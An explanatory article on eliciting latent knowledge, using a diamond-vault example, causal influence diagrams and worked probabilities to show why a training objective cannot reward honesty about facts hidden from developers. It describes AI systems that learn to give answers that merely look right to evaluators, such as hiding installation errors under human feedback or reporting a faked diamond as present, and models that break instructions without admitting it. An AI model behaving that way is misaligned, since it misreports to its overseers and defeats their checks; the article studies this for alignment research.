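# Eliciting latent knowledge: why a training objective cannot depend directly on facts hidden from the developers

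## Asking an AI about facts its developers cannot check

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its developers cannot observe. A fact is latent for anyone who does not observe it directly, which in ELK normally means the developers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC works on the theory of AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want of them. The report explains the problem with a story about a vault.

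### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the diamond's room through a camera. The building also has many other sensors and many actuators (devices that act on the building). Operating them together is too complicated for a person, so the owners train an AI to do it.

The core of that AI is a predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts the footage the camera would record next. People watch samples of predicted footage and judge how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

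The weakness is that people rate only the footage. Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one has been removed. This footage looks just as good as footage of a safe diamond, so the search cannot distinguish the two.

Christiano and colleagues argued that the predictor often does have a way. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera and takes the stone. A predictor that registers the theft but not the tampering will forecast an empty pedestal, and it will be wrong. To get the footage right, its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere. (A predictor that missed the whole burglary would also forecast a diamond, by luck. That would not count as knowledge for Christiano and colleagues, who looked for a feature of the computation that tracks the fact reliably and to which the predictor owes its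 good forecasts.)

If people could ask the system "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and rely on the answer, they could reject every plan that gets a "no" without needing to understand how the theft worked.

It is hard to define what a neural network "knows," and Christiano and colleagues offered no formal definition. They thought research could begin without one because some failures are clear under any definition. In a clear failure, the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer, yet correctly predicts the observable consequences of the event it denies. A thief swapping the diamond for a replica is a clear case. They set aside puzzles such as someone replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. They called the version of the problem restricted to plain questions about the world "narrow" ELK.

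The problem has since come up outside the vault example. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes ELK as a fundamental obstacle that people have raised to any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that relies on the AI being honest. If a model's outputs don't have to reflect what it has learned, a guarantee about the outputs doesn't show what the model has learned.

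### Stating the problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines ELK as the problem of designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system which honestly reports its beliefs. Most of the words in that definition have a technical meaning.

The *agent* is the AI system that the developers train to answer questions. It may also act in the world, as the SmartVault AI does. Friedl and colleagues mostly use a simpler case, a weather reporter that reads a list of measurements and answers questions about the weather.

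A variable is any fact that could have turned out differently, such as the temperature or whether the sun was shining. A *question* asks for the value of one variable. An *answer* names one value without giving a probability, as in "the sun was shining" rather than "sunshine, with probability 0.6". Friedl and colleagues chose flat assertions partly because today's language models mostly communicate with people that way.

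The *evaluator* is the person or mechanism that scores the answers during training, such as someone watching a video or a program that compares each answer with a record. The *training objective* is the function that turns what the evaluator observes, including the answer, into a reward or loss. For the weather reporter, an objective could give 1 when the agent correctly states a temperature that appears in the report, and 0 otherwise.

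Developers choose the training objective, the situations from which the training data come, and the learning algorithm that turns those data into a trained agent. Together, these choices make up the *training strategy*. A solution to ELK is a training strategy that produces an agent that answers honestly even about variables that are latent for the developers.

The word "capable" is needed because without it, an agent that had learned nothing could pass by honestly reporting its worthless guesses. Friedl and colleagues use a demanding definition, in which a *robustly capable* agent behaves optimally under every *distribution shift*, or change in how situations arise. For example, the weather reporter might train on reports where the temperature averages 10°C and then receive reports from a hotter country, where it averages 20°C. Or the wind gauge at the station might jam and read "no wind"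 from then on. If a robustly capable agent's reward depends on the actual wind and it learns that the gauge has jammed, it stops repeating the reading and relies on the other measurements, or on how windy the place usually is.

The shift to worry about in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is from training to use. During training, somebody scores the model's answers. Afterwards, people ask it questions without rewarding honest replies. The developers need its honesty to carry over to these questions, including ones whose answers they could never have scored.

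### Honest answers and truthful answers

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts and *honest* if it states what the agent itself considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and the referee gives offside, his call is honest but not truthful.

A referee can also go wrong with perfect information. Suppose the linesmen never make a mistake, but he believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He too says what he thinks, but he is wrong because he misunderstands how the reports are produced.

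In symbols, let $Y$ be the variable in question, $D$ the answer, and $o$ everything the agent observes before answering. The answer $D = y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if, for every other value $\hat{y}$ that the variable could take,

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o),$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the agent's own probabilities. The facts do not appear in this condition. Only the agent's picture of them does, which is why even a badly informed agent can always be honest. Friedl and colleagues represent that picture as a causal model of the world, and "belief" in their account commits nobody to the view that an AI has a mind.

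*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes dishonesty, where a system asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes", from incompetence, where it fails to form accurate "beliefs". Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test on this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, and they counted a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. This is a sensible way to catch a model that changes its answer under pressure. It helps less with ELK, where the neutral answer is itself in doubt, because a system could consistently tell its developers that the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks fine, even when nothing pushes it to lie.

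Developers also cannot simply look up a model's beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors for language models and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Some philosophers think that "saying what one believes" is too thin an account of honesty. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) ties honesty to trust instead, and discusses a woman whose new boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week. She replies that the ex has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him last night. Her reply is plainly dishonest although she believes every word of it. The objection seems right about conversation in general. It has less force against ELK as Friedl and colleagues state it, and the thin account is enough for asking about a diamond, because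 an answer there has to give the value of the variable in the question. "Have you seen him?" would need a yes or a no, and the remark about mononucleosis is neither.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Whether developers can reward an answer depends on who sees what, and a *causal influence diagram* is a way of drawing that. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to work out which behaviour a given training set-up encourages. A diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. In the version that Friedl and colleagues draw, the shapes mean the following:

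- A circle is a fact about the world, such as whether it rains.
- A square is a decision.
- A diamond (the shape, not the gem) is a reward.

An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow from a fact to a decision, which is drawn as a square, means that the decision-maker sees that fact before choosing. Everitt and colleagues call these arrows information links, and the decision-maker observes only the facts that have one running directly to the decision. Arrows into a reward show what the reward depends on.

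Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain the notation with the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass. Rain is a circle, his choice to run the sprinkler is a square, and the greenness of the grass is a diamond. Rain and the sprinkler both have arrows to the grass. Rain also has an arrow to the sprinkler, because Mr Jones looks outside before he decides. Without that last arrow, rain would still water the grass, but Mr Jones would have to decide without knowing whether it had rained.

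The example also includes birds that like to eat grass seed. The birds cannot see from a distance whether there is new seed on the lawn, so the diagram has no arrow from the seed to their decision. But they can see the sprinkler, which Mr Jones runs more often when the grass is new. A decision-maker may therefore be able to guess a fact from what it can see, even when a missing arrow means it cannot observe that fact directly.

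A distribution shift changes how one or more of the nodes behave. When the wind gauge jams, for example, the reading no longer responds to the wind.

### A vault with numbers

The SmartVault is too complex for exact reasoning about rewards, so this section uses a much simpler vault. The agent's only task is to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" with "present" or "gone".

The diamond is gone in 10% of cases. When it is present, the camera always shows it. When it is gone, the camera still shows a diamond 30% of the time, for example because the thief has left a replica or interfered with the picture. The vault also has a floor sensor, which always correctly shows whether the diamond is there.

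| The diamond | How often | What the camera shows | What the floor sensor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 90% of cases | Always a diamond | Present |
| Gone | 10% of cases | A diamond in 30% of these cases, an empty pedestal in the other 70% | Gone |

The developers see only the camera. The agent sees the camera and the floor sensor.

A causal influence diagram of the vault has circles for the diamond's presence, the camera picture and the floor reading. Arrows run from the diamond's presence to the picture and the reading, because it influences both. The agent's answer is a square, with arrows from the picture and the reading. The score is a diamond shape, with arrows from the picture and the answer. No arrow runs to the score from the floor reading or the diamond's presence, because the developers cannot compute a score from what they cannot see.

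The small vault deliberately leaves out what ARC described as the core difficulty of its 2021 report, which is working out how the AI's model of the world corresponds to the one that people use. An AI might represent the room as a field of particles, with nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond". In the small vault, the agent and the developers share a short list of facts and the words for them, an assumption Friedl and colleagues also make. If training for honesty runs into problems here, the difficulty of mapping between the two models can't be the cause.

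The agent also has enough information. Once it has learned what the floor reading means, its honest answer is true in every case, even when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there. The developers most want to hear about those cases, but an agent that answered "present" would look right to anyone watching the camera. The problem is how to train honest answers about the diamond when the score can depend only on the answer and the camera.

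## Working out who each fact is hidden from

Before the developers write a training objective for the vault, they need to know which facts it could use. They can list every variable in the situation and mark, for each party, whether that party observes it. Friedl and colleagues use the causal influence diagram to decide this. A variable is *observable* for a party if it has an arrow into that party's decision, and *latent* for that party otherwise.

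Developers also make a decision when they score an answer, and they too see only some of the variables. Diagrams of an AI's situation often leave the developers out, as Friedl and colleagues point out. The list therefore needs one column for what the AI can see when it answers and another for what the developers can see when they score the answer.

| Variable | For the agent, when it answers | For the developers, when they score |
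|---|---|---|
| What the camera shows | Observable | Observable |
| What the floor sensor reads | Observable | Latent |
| Whether the diamond is there | Latent | Latent |
| The agent's answer | Its own choice | Observable |

A variable is latent for a party if that party would have to infer it, even when the inference is easy. The table therefore treats the diamond's presence as latent for the agent, which can always tell whether the diamond is there but has to work it out from a floor reading.

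Friedl and colleagues call a variable *knowable* for a party if every set of observations that the party might receive leaves only one possible value. The diamond's presence is knowable for the agent but not for the developers. In 1,000 cases, the camera shows an empty pedestal about 70 times, and the developers can then be sure that the diamond has gone. It shows a diamond the other 930 times, but in 30 of those the diamond has also gone, and the developers cannot tell these 30 from the other 900 by looking at the picture. So it helps to ask who receives each variable, and who could work it out from what they do receive.

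Whether a fact is latent depends on who is trying to observe it. The floor sensor's reading is latent for the developers because they cannot see it. If an engineer ran a cable from the sensor to their screen, the reading would become observable for them, even though the sensor had not changed.

### Three meanings of "latent"

The word has two other common uses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

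In statistics and causal modelling, a latent variable is one that is not recorded in the data. *Pearls of Causality #7* (2021) explains that Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modelling, defines a latent structure as a causal graph together with a list of which of its variables are observed. For example, a statistician who receives an unexplained logbook of camera pictures and floor readings from the vault would see that the two columns mostly agree, and could naturally guess that they share an unrecorded cause, which is in fact the diamond. Because there is only one logbook and one reader, there is no need to specify whom the diamond is latent for. Friedl and colleagues contrast their definition with Pearl's because theirs involves several parties who see different things.

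People who study language models often use "hidden" in a different sense, for knowledge that a model holds but does not express. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures this kind of knowledge. It counts a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of the model's internal workings ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outward behaviour does. The internal method found more knowledge in all three language models tested, with an average relative gap of 40%. But the researchers needed the correct answers to measure accuracy, so these facts were not hidden from them.

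In ELK, a latent fact is one hidden from the person asking the question. The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues refers to a predictor's "latent knowledge of off-screen events", which covers both knowledge the predictor does not express and events that people cannot see. Friedl and colleagues noticed that the report never specifies who latent facts are hidden from. They chose the questioner, because every difficulty in the report arises where the developers cannot observe the fact.

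It seems right to call a fact hidden when the developers cannot check it, whether or not the agent reports it. If an agent misreports what the camera shows, it knows something it does not express, but the developers can see the same picture and mark the answer wrong, so ordinary training can deal with it. If an agent honestly says that the diamond is gone while the camera still shows one, it is withholding nothing, but the training objective cannot depend directly on whether the diamond is there because the developers cannot check.

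### Four combinations

With two parties, there are four possible combinations of who can see a variable.

Sometimes both the developers and the agent can observe a fact. If the developers read the same weather report as a weather-reporting agent, they can compare the agent's answer about the temperature with the report.

The developers may also see something that the agent does not, such as readings from another weather station. They don't need to ask the agent for those readings, but they can use them to score its guesses about wind.

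The floor sensor is the reverse case, where the agent sees something that the developers do not. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune as a historical example. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from its calculated path, attributed this to the pull of an unknown planet, and worked out where that planet should be. Neptune was still latent for all of them, even though they had a good idea of its position. One night in September 1846, Johann Gottfried Galle turned a telescope on the predicted region and found the planet about one degree from the calculated spot. In a causal influence diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision. Neptune was still latent for every other astronomer that night, so Galle was the person to ask about it.

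Finally, a variable can be hidden from both the agent and the developers. The weather report lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, so neither of them observes it. Anyone reading the report can still guess at it, because sunshine influences the measurements. The diamond's presence is also hidden from both.

Friedl and colleagues require only that the fact be latent for the questioner, whether or not it is also latent for the agent. They include facts the agent cannot see because the agent may still be able to guess them much better than the developers can.

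### Having the data and being able to use them

In the small vault, the agent's advantage comes entirely from an extra sensor. Friedl and colleagues also describe a case where the agent and the human have the same observables. An autonomous drone navigates with a camera and with LiDAR, which measures distances by laser and produces a cloud of points. Both feeds go directly to the drone's AI and to a human operator. The sizes and shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but the AI may judge them far better because the operator cannot interpret the point cloud.

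James Challis was in a similar position when he searched for Neptune from Cambridge in the summer of 1846. He recorded the planet twice in August without recognising it, because he did not have an up-to-date star map. Its light had reached him, but he could not tell that it came from a planet.

The developers' list needs separate entries for access to data and skill at inference because they call for different remedies. In the small vault, a cable to the floor sensor would supply the missing data. The drone's operator already has all the LiDAR data, so better access would not help.

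The 2021 report is mostly about facts that people miss because they lack skill. In Christiano and colleagues' test case, the people who label the training data see the footage before the SmartVault acts, the full sequence of actions and the footage afterwards, so they have all the information the predictor works from, and more. They can still miss a theft because they do not understand what a complicated sequence of actions does.

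Friedl and colleagues cover only part of this gap. An agent might infer more than a person because it has a better model of the world, or because it can do more calculation with the same model. They exclude the second possibility by assuming that every party makes the best possible use of its model. In their formula for the evaluator's best guess, they also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which they call overly optimistic. An evaluator who fitted the formula would interpret the LiDAR data as well as the drone does. To represent the real operator, the diagram would need a separate account of the operator's beliefs about the world, which they leave to future work.

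### The agent's beliefs are hidden too

The list for the vault leaves out the agent's beliefs about the diamond, which the developers would very much like to see. If nobody can interpret the agent's internal workings, these beliefs are also latent for the developers.

Hidden beliefs are a problem even when developers can observe the fact itself. Suppose the linesmen correctly flag a player offside. The referee, who wrongly thinks someone has bribed them, believes the player was onside but goes along with them to avoid an argument. His call is truthful but dishonest, and anyone who checked it against a replay would mark it correct. Developers who can observe the fact can check whether a model's answer is true, but to check directly whether it is honest, they would have to observe the model's belief. Some methods try to read beliefs from a model's internal activity, but for now developers should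 mark beliefs as latent.

The developers' beliefs are latent for the agent too, though often much easier to infer. An agent that sees the same camera picture as the developers can usually predict what they will conclude from it.

### When the developers' concept matches nothing in the agent's model

A list of variables is useful only if both parties divide up the world in the same way. Wentworth argues in the essay *The Pointers Problem* that they may not.

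Wentworth starts from the point that people care about how the world is, not only how it looks to them. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks which is best. In one, a genocide is taking place, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In another, the pictures include a news report of mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people mind mass graves only when they appear in the news. So far this is much like the SmartVault, where people rate the footage rather than the room.

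Wentworth then observes that the things people care about, such as other people, trees and cars, are not in anyone's raw sense data. The mind infers a tree from the light that reaches the eye. Trees are therefore latent variables in a person's model of the world, and human values depend mostly on such variables. But a variable in someone's model need not correspond to anything outside it.

The essay's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. They want the ghosts to *be* happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, a helpful AI that adopts the person's model of the world may make wrong predictions, but a more accurate model would not contain the thing the person cares about. This is a case of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, the general difficulty of finding out what, if anything, the variables in someone's model refer to in the world or in another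 model.

A reader who replied to the essay noted that people have often discovered that something they valued was not real, and suggested that an AI could learn how they would want, on reflection, to deal with such a discovery. This is sensible for an AI that acts on people's behalf, but it helps less with a question such as "Are the ghosts happy?", because the answer would be the value of a variable that the AI does not have.

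Wentworth does not think every concept is like this. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and you can learn something about one tree by examining another. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this pattern.

Christiano and colleagues saw the pointers problem as essentially the same as what they call *ontology identification*. An ontology here is the set of things into which a model divides the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the AI's ontology differs from the developers', and ontology identification means working out how the two correspond.

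Translating the predictor's variables into a person's is sometimes easy. Suppose the predictor has one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A program could search the points for the diamond and look up which of the person's values covers that place. The predictor has no variable for the diamond's location, but anyone with the right program could compute it from the variables the predictor does have.

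In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues also gave harder examples. An AI might think in terms of vibrating strings while people think in terms of particles, though Christiano's team thought such a deep difference about physics was unlikely. Or an AI might predict the course of a society from principles that never mention what any individual wants or believes. They worried most about mismatches too messy to describe in such terms. Researchers could recognise some of the structure and computation inside large language models, but there was a lot they could not recognise. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

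### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains a counterpart to its own concept. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observables with a latent variable, and Alice's may be quite different from Bob's. The only requirement is that each variable fully accounts for the connection between the observables, so that once you know its value, seeing $X_1$ doesn't help you predict $X_2$.

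Alice wants a guarantee that her variable, $\Lambda$, can be computed from Bob's, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when each observable on its own is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{for some functions } f_1 \text{ and } f_2.$$

They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Temperature is their standard example. In a gas that has settled down, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, and you can work it out from either one. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

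Alice needs such a strong condition because Bob could use either observable as his latent variable. $X_1$ qualifies because the two observables are independent once $X_1$ is known, and $X_2$ qualifies for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. The condition is also sufficient. If $\Lambda$ can be computed from either observable alone, it is information that the two share, and any variable that fully explains their connection must contain it.

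The small vault fails this test. Let the observables be the camera picture and the floor reading, and let Alice's variable be whether the diamond is there. Her variable explains the connection between the two instruments. The floor reading determines whether the diamond is there, but the picture does not, because the camera sometimes shows a diamond that has gone. Bob could therefore build a model around the variable "what the camera shows", with no variable for the diamond, and predict both instruments exactly as well as Alice. When his variable has the value "a diamond", there is still about a 3% chance that the real diamond is missing.

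Now suppose the vault has a second faultless floor sensor, and the two sensors are the observables. Each sensor alone is enough to tell whether the diamond is there, so the guarantee holds. Any latent variable Bob uses to explain why the sensors always agree must reveal whether the diamond is in the vault.

This is useful, but it would not be enough for the developers. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not which of the many possible translations is the right one. Natural latents also do not always exist, and the interesting ones are usually only approximate, although Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds under small departures from the conditions.

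They also argue that minds tend to arrive at similar concepts in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already picked out its likely meanings. Different neural networks seem to develop largely similar internal representations, some of which appear to match human concepts. This is good reason to expect that a capable AI will have a concept close to "diamond". It is weaker evidence about the part of a network that nobody has managed to interpret, which is where Christiano and colleagues expected the problem to arise.

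Friedl and colleagues keep the agent's beliefs hidden from the developers. They assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables and the names for them, which rules out ontology mismatch. They also assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. If the wind gauge reads zero, the agent believes that it reads zero, though it may doubt that the air is still.

Without a shared set of variables, even their definition of honesty fails, because an agent that lacks a variable has no most probable value to report for it. They acknowledge that this might make ELK hard even to define for an AI that understands the world very differently. Developers who rely on the framework assume that the words in their questions refer to something in the agent's model. This assumption is more likely to hold for "Is the diamond in the vault?" than for "Are the guards loyal?"

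## Writing an objective the developers can compute

A training objective is a calculation that the developers have to carry out, by hand or with a program, for every answer the agent gives. It can use only values available to them or the program. In the vault example, these are the camera picture and the agent's answer.

Friedl and colleagues' definition of a training strategy requires every input to the training objective to come from $\mathbf{O}$, the set of variables the developers observe. The agent's answer is in $\mathbf{O}$ because the developers receive it, but a fact $Y$ that is latent for the developers is not, so the causal influence diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to the reward $U$. Each row of the training data records what the developers observed, the reward, the distribution the case came from and the agent's *policy*, which is its rule for turning observations into answers.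 No column records $Y$, so changing the learning algorithm would not make $Y$ available to the objective.

Developers can check a proposed objective by imagining two cases that look identical to them and differ only in the hidden fact. If the objective gives the two cases different scores, the developers cannot compute it. An objective that awards one point when the agent correctly reports whether the diamond is present fails this check. Suppose the camera shows a diamond and the agent answers "present". The score should be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if a thief has left a replica, but the developers cannot tell which happened. Adding chance to the score would not help, because a random number carries no information about the diamond.

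### What the agent can expect to earn

As before, let $o$ be everything the agent observes before answering, and let $\Pr_A$ stand for the agent's own probabilities.

If the developers could observe $Y$, they could give a reward of 1 for an answer $d$ that matches it and 0 for any other answer. The agent's expected reward for answering $d$ would then be $\Pr_A(Y = d \mid o)$, so it would do best by giving the value it thinks most probable, which is the honest answer. In Friedl and colleagues' example, a football referee who earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms does best by calling what he believes. Rewarding true answers therefore encourages honesty even in an agent that is sometimes mistaken.

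Now let $c$ be everything the developers observe apart from the answer, and let $u(c, d)$ be the reward they compute. Assume that the answer does not itself change $c$. The agent may be unsure about both $Y$ and $c$, so its expected reward weights each combination by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid o, d] \;=\; \sum_{y}\sum_{c} \Pr\nolimits_A(y, c \mid o)\,u(c, d) \;=\; \sum_{c} \Pr\nolimits_A(c \mid o)\,u(c, d).$$

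The sum over $y$ disappears because $u(c, d)$ does not contain $y$. Adding up the probabilities for every value of $y$ just leaves the probability of $c$. The agent's view of $Y$ can now matter only through its forecast of what the developers will see:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(c \mid o) \;=\; \sum_{y} \Pr\nolimits_A(c \mid y, o)\,\Pr\nolimits_A(y \mid o).$$

If the agent already sees $c$ when it answers, its expected reward is $u(c, d)$. This is true in the vault, where the agent sees the camera picture. The agent can tell from its floor reading whether the diamond is there, but that information cannot change which answer gets the most reward.

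Everitt and colleagues show how to determine this from a causal influence diagram. An observation cannot raise a decision-maker's reward if the decision and the decision-maker's other observations together block every path from that observation to the reward. In the vault, one path runs from the floor reading back to the diamond, then to the picture, then to the score. The agent sees the picture, which blocks that path. All other paths pass through the agent's answer and are also blocked. They also proved that no test using the diagram alone can do better, because if any path stays open, some choice of probabilities and rewards makes the observation worth having.

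### Scoring the vault

The developers know how often thefts happen and how often the camera misses them. When the picture shows a diamond, they can work out the probability of a theft:

$$\Pr(\text{gone} \mid \text{diamond shown}) \;=\; \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.3} \;=\; \frac{0.03}{0.93} \;\approx\; 3.2\%.$$

The developers could then give a score of 1 to the answer that agrees with their best guess and 0 to the other answer. Alternatively, they could account for their uncertainty by scoring each answer according to its probability of being true. That probability would be the best available estimate of the score they would give if they could see the diamond.

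| The camera shows | The floor sensor reads | Honest answer | Right-or-wrong score for "present" / "gone" | Probability score for "present" / "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Present | "Present" | 1 / 0 | 0.968 / 0.032 |
| A diamond | Gone | "Gone" | 1 / 0 | 0.968 / 0.032 |
| An empty pedestal | Gone | "Gone" | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The scores are the same in the first two rows, although the honest answers differ. Under either objective, the agent scores highest by answering "present" whenever the camera shows a diamond.

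No other choice of scores would solve this. An objective for the vault consists of four numbers, one for each combination of picture and answer, and only two of them apply when the picture shows a diamond. If "present" earns more than "gone", the agent scores highest by saying "present" in all 930 such cases out of 1,000. If "gone" earns more, it scores highest by saying "gone" in all 930, which is a false alarm in 900 of them. This could happen if the developers were so worried about theft that they valued a correct "gone" at 100 points and a correct "present" at 1. With a diamond in the picture, "gone" would then be worth about 3.2 points on average and "present" about 0.97. If the two answers earn the same, honesty scores no better than any other way of choosing between them.

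A more ambitious objective could score thousands of answers together. The developers expect the diamond to be missing in 3.2% of the cases where the camera shows one, so they could reward the agent for answering "gone" at about that rate. But consider an agent that ignores the floor sensor. It answers "gone" when the pedestal is empty, and when the picture shows a diamond it answers "gone" at random 3.2% of the time. Its pictures and answers then occur together exactly as often as an honest agent's do:

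- a diamond and "present" in 90% of cases
- a diamond and "gone" in 3%
- an empty pedestal and "gone" in 7%.

Every objective that uses only pictures and answers, even if it combines many of them, gives these two agents the same expected reward. Yet among 1,000 cases that include 30 hidden thefts, the honest agent reports all 30 and the random agent reports roughly 1.

### What "directly" means

The score in the vault still depends *indirectly* on the diamond, because a theft can change the picture, and the score depends on the picture. For example, an agent that always answers "present" gets full marks on the right-or-wrong objective when the diamond is there, but only 30% of the time when it is gone, because the camera usually shows the empty pedestal. If the dependence were *direct*, the score could change with the diamond even when the picture and the answer stayed the same.

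An objective that depends only indirectly on hidden facts can still reward the agent for using its knowledge of them, if the agent has to answer before the developers' evidence arrives. Suppose the developers ask about the diamond before the camera takes its picture, when the agent has only the floor reading. They later give 1 point for the answer "present" if the picture shows a diamond, or for "gone" if it shows an empty pedestal.

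If the floor sensor reads "present", the camera will certainly show a diamond, so "present" earns 1 point. If it reads "gone", the agent expects an empty pedestal with probability 0.7, so "gone" earns 0.7 points on average and "present" earns 0.3. The honest answer now earns the most points on average in every case, including thefts that the camera will miss. An agent that follows the sensor earns about 970 points over 1,000 cases. Without the sensor, its best strategy would be to always answer "present", which would earn 930 points. In the diagram, the path from the floor reading to the score is now open, because the agent no longer sees the picture before it answers.

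But the agent is still earning points for predicting the picture. Suppose thieves improved and fooled the camera 60% of the time. When the floor sensor read "gone", the agent would be just as sure of a theft as before, but its best answer would switch to "present", which would now earn 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.4 for "gone". Developers who score answers against outcomes revealed later therefore need to check how closely those outcomes match the fact they care about.

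### Learning the reward from people

Developers often base the reward on human judgement instead of writing it as a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, and another model learns to predict which attempts they prefer. Training then rewards the system for attempts that this model rates highly. Human judgement may capture some of what a formula would leave out.

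*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF when the system sees everything that happens and the people see only part of it. It assumes that a person forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, and tends to prefer the attempt that seems better under that belief. It proves that when what a person sees is fully determined by what happened, RLHF favours the policy whose attempts *look* best to that person.

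In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. Because the reward is learned from people's comparisons, it cannot depend directly on a failure those people did not see.

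Lang and colleagues also describe an exception, which they call unrealistic. If the person knew exactly which policy the system was following and could reason perfectly about its environment, their feedback would be right on average, even if they saw none of the results. In the vault, developers who knew that one agent always reported the floor reading and another followed the picture could calculate that the first was right every time and the second in 97% of cases, so they could prefer the first without seeing a diamond.

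This avoids the argument because it scores the agent's rule rather than its answers. But the developers would have to know what the rule is. They can store a neural network's policy as a long list of numbers, but having those numbers isn't enough to know whether the policy follows the floor sensor or the picture.

### Games and simulations

A training objective can depend on facts hidden from the agent if the evaluator can observe them. For example, a program that trains an agent to play a card game can reward it according to cards that the agent has not seen, because the program has those cards in memory.

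*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of methods built on this difference. Training uses a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward the agent will go on to earn, using information the agent does not receive. Existing methods usually give the critic the full state of the environment, which Ebi and colleagues say is often unrealistic. They show that the critic can work with any signal that depends on the state, and that a well-chosen signal can match or outperform full access. These methods rely on the trainer knowing more than the agent, which is the reverse of the situation that makes ELK hard.

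Roboticists face this constraint when they move from simulation to the real world. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) explains that rewards are usually easy to specify in simulations and video games, where the programmer has full access to the state. In the real world, judging how well a robot has done can be a difficult perception problem. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists some of the usual remedies: building a vision system to detect the relevant objects, writing rules of thumb for turning pixels into rewards, or adding instruments to the environment. Each remedy gives the evaluator something new to observe or a better way to use what it already observes.

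Another option is to estimate the hidden state and compute the reward from the estimate. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) takes this approach to controlling a physical system from partial measurements. It notes that researchers commonly assume the reward is observable even when the full state is not, but a real controller cannot rely on this. Training also became unstable when the reward was computed from the true state while the critic used an estimate that differed from the true state. Using the estimate for both the reward and the critic avoided the mismatch. The developers of the vault do much the same when they reward each answer according to its probability of being true, and their estimate can be no better than the picture allows.

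The developers could also build a simulated vault and reward true answers about its diamond, because their program would store the diamond's location. This objective would be correct in the simulation. In the real vault, they would have to rely on the agent's honesty carrying over.

### Rewarding sincerity

Developers who cannot check whether an answer is true normally cannot check whether it is sincere either, because the agent's beliefs are also latent for them. To reward sincerity, they would need to know whether the agent said what it believed, even though they would not need to know where the diamond was. An objective that depends only on the agent's behaviour therefore cannot directly reward the answers the agent believes.

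OpenAI has nevertheless trained a model with a reward intended purely for honesty. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers a request and then writes a separate "confession". The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and states whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce that reward. Training does not require labels showing whether the model followed its instructions. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to admit it 4.4% of the time on average.

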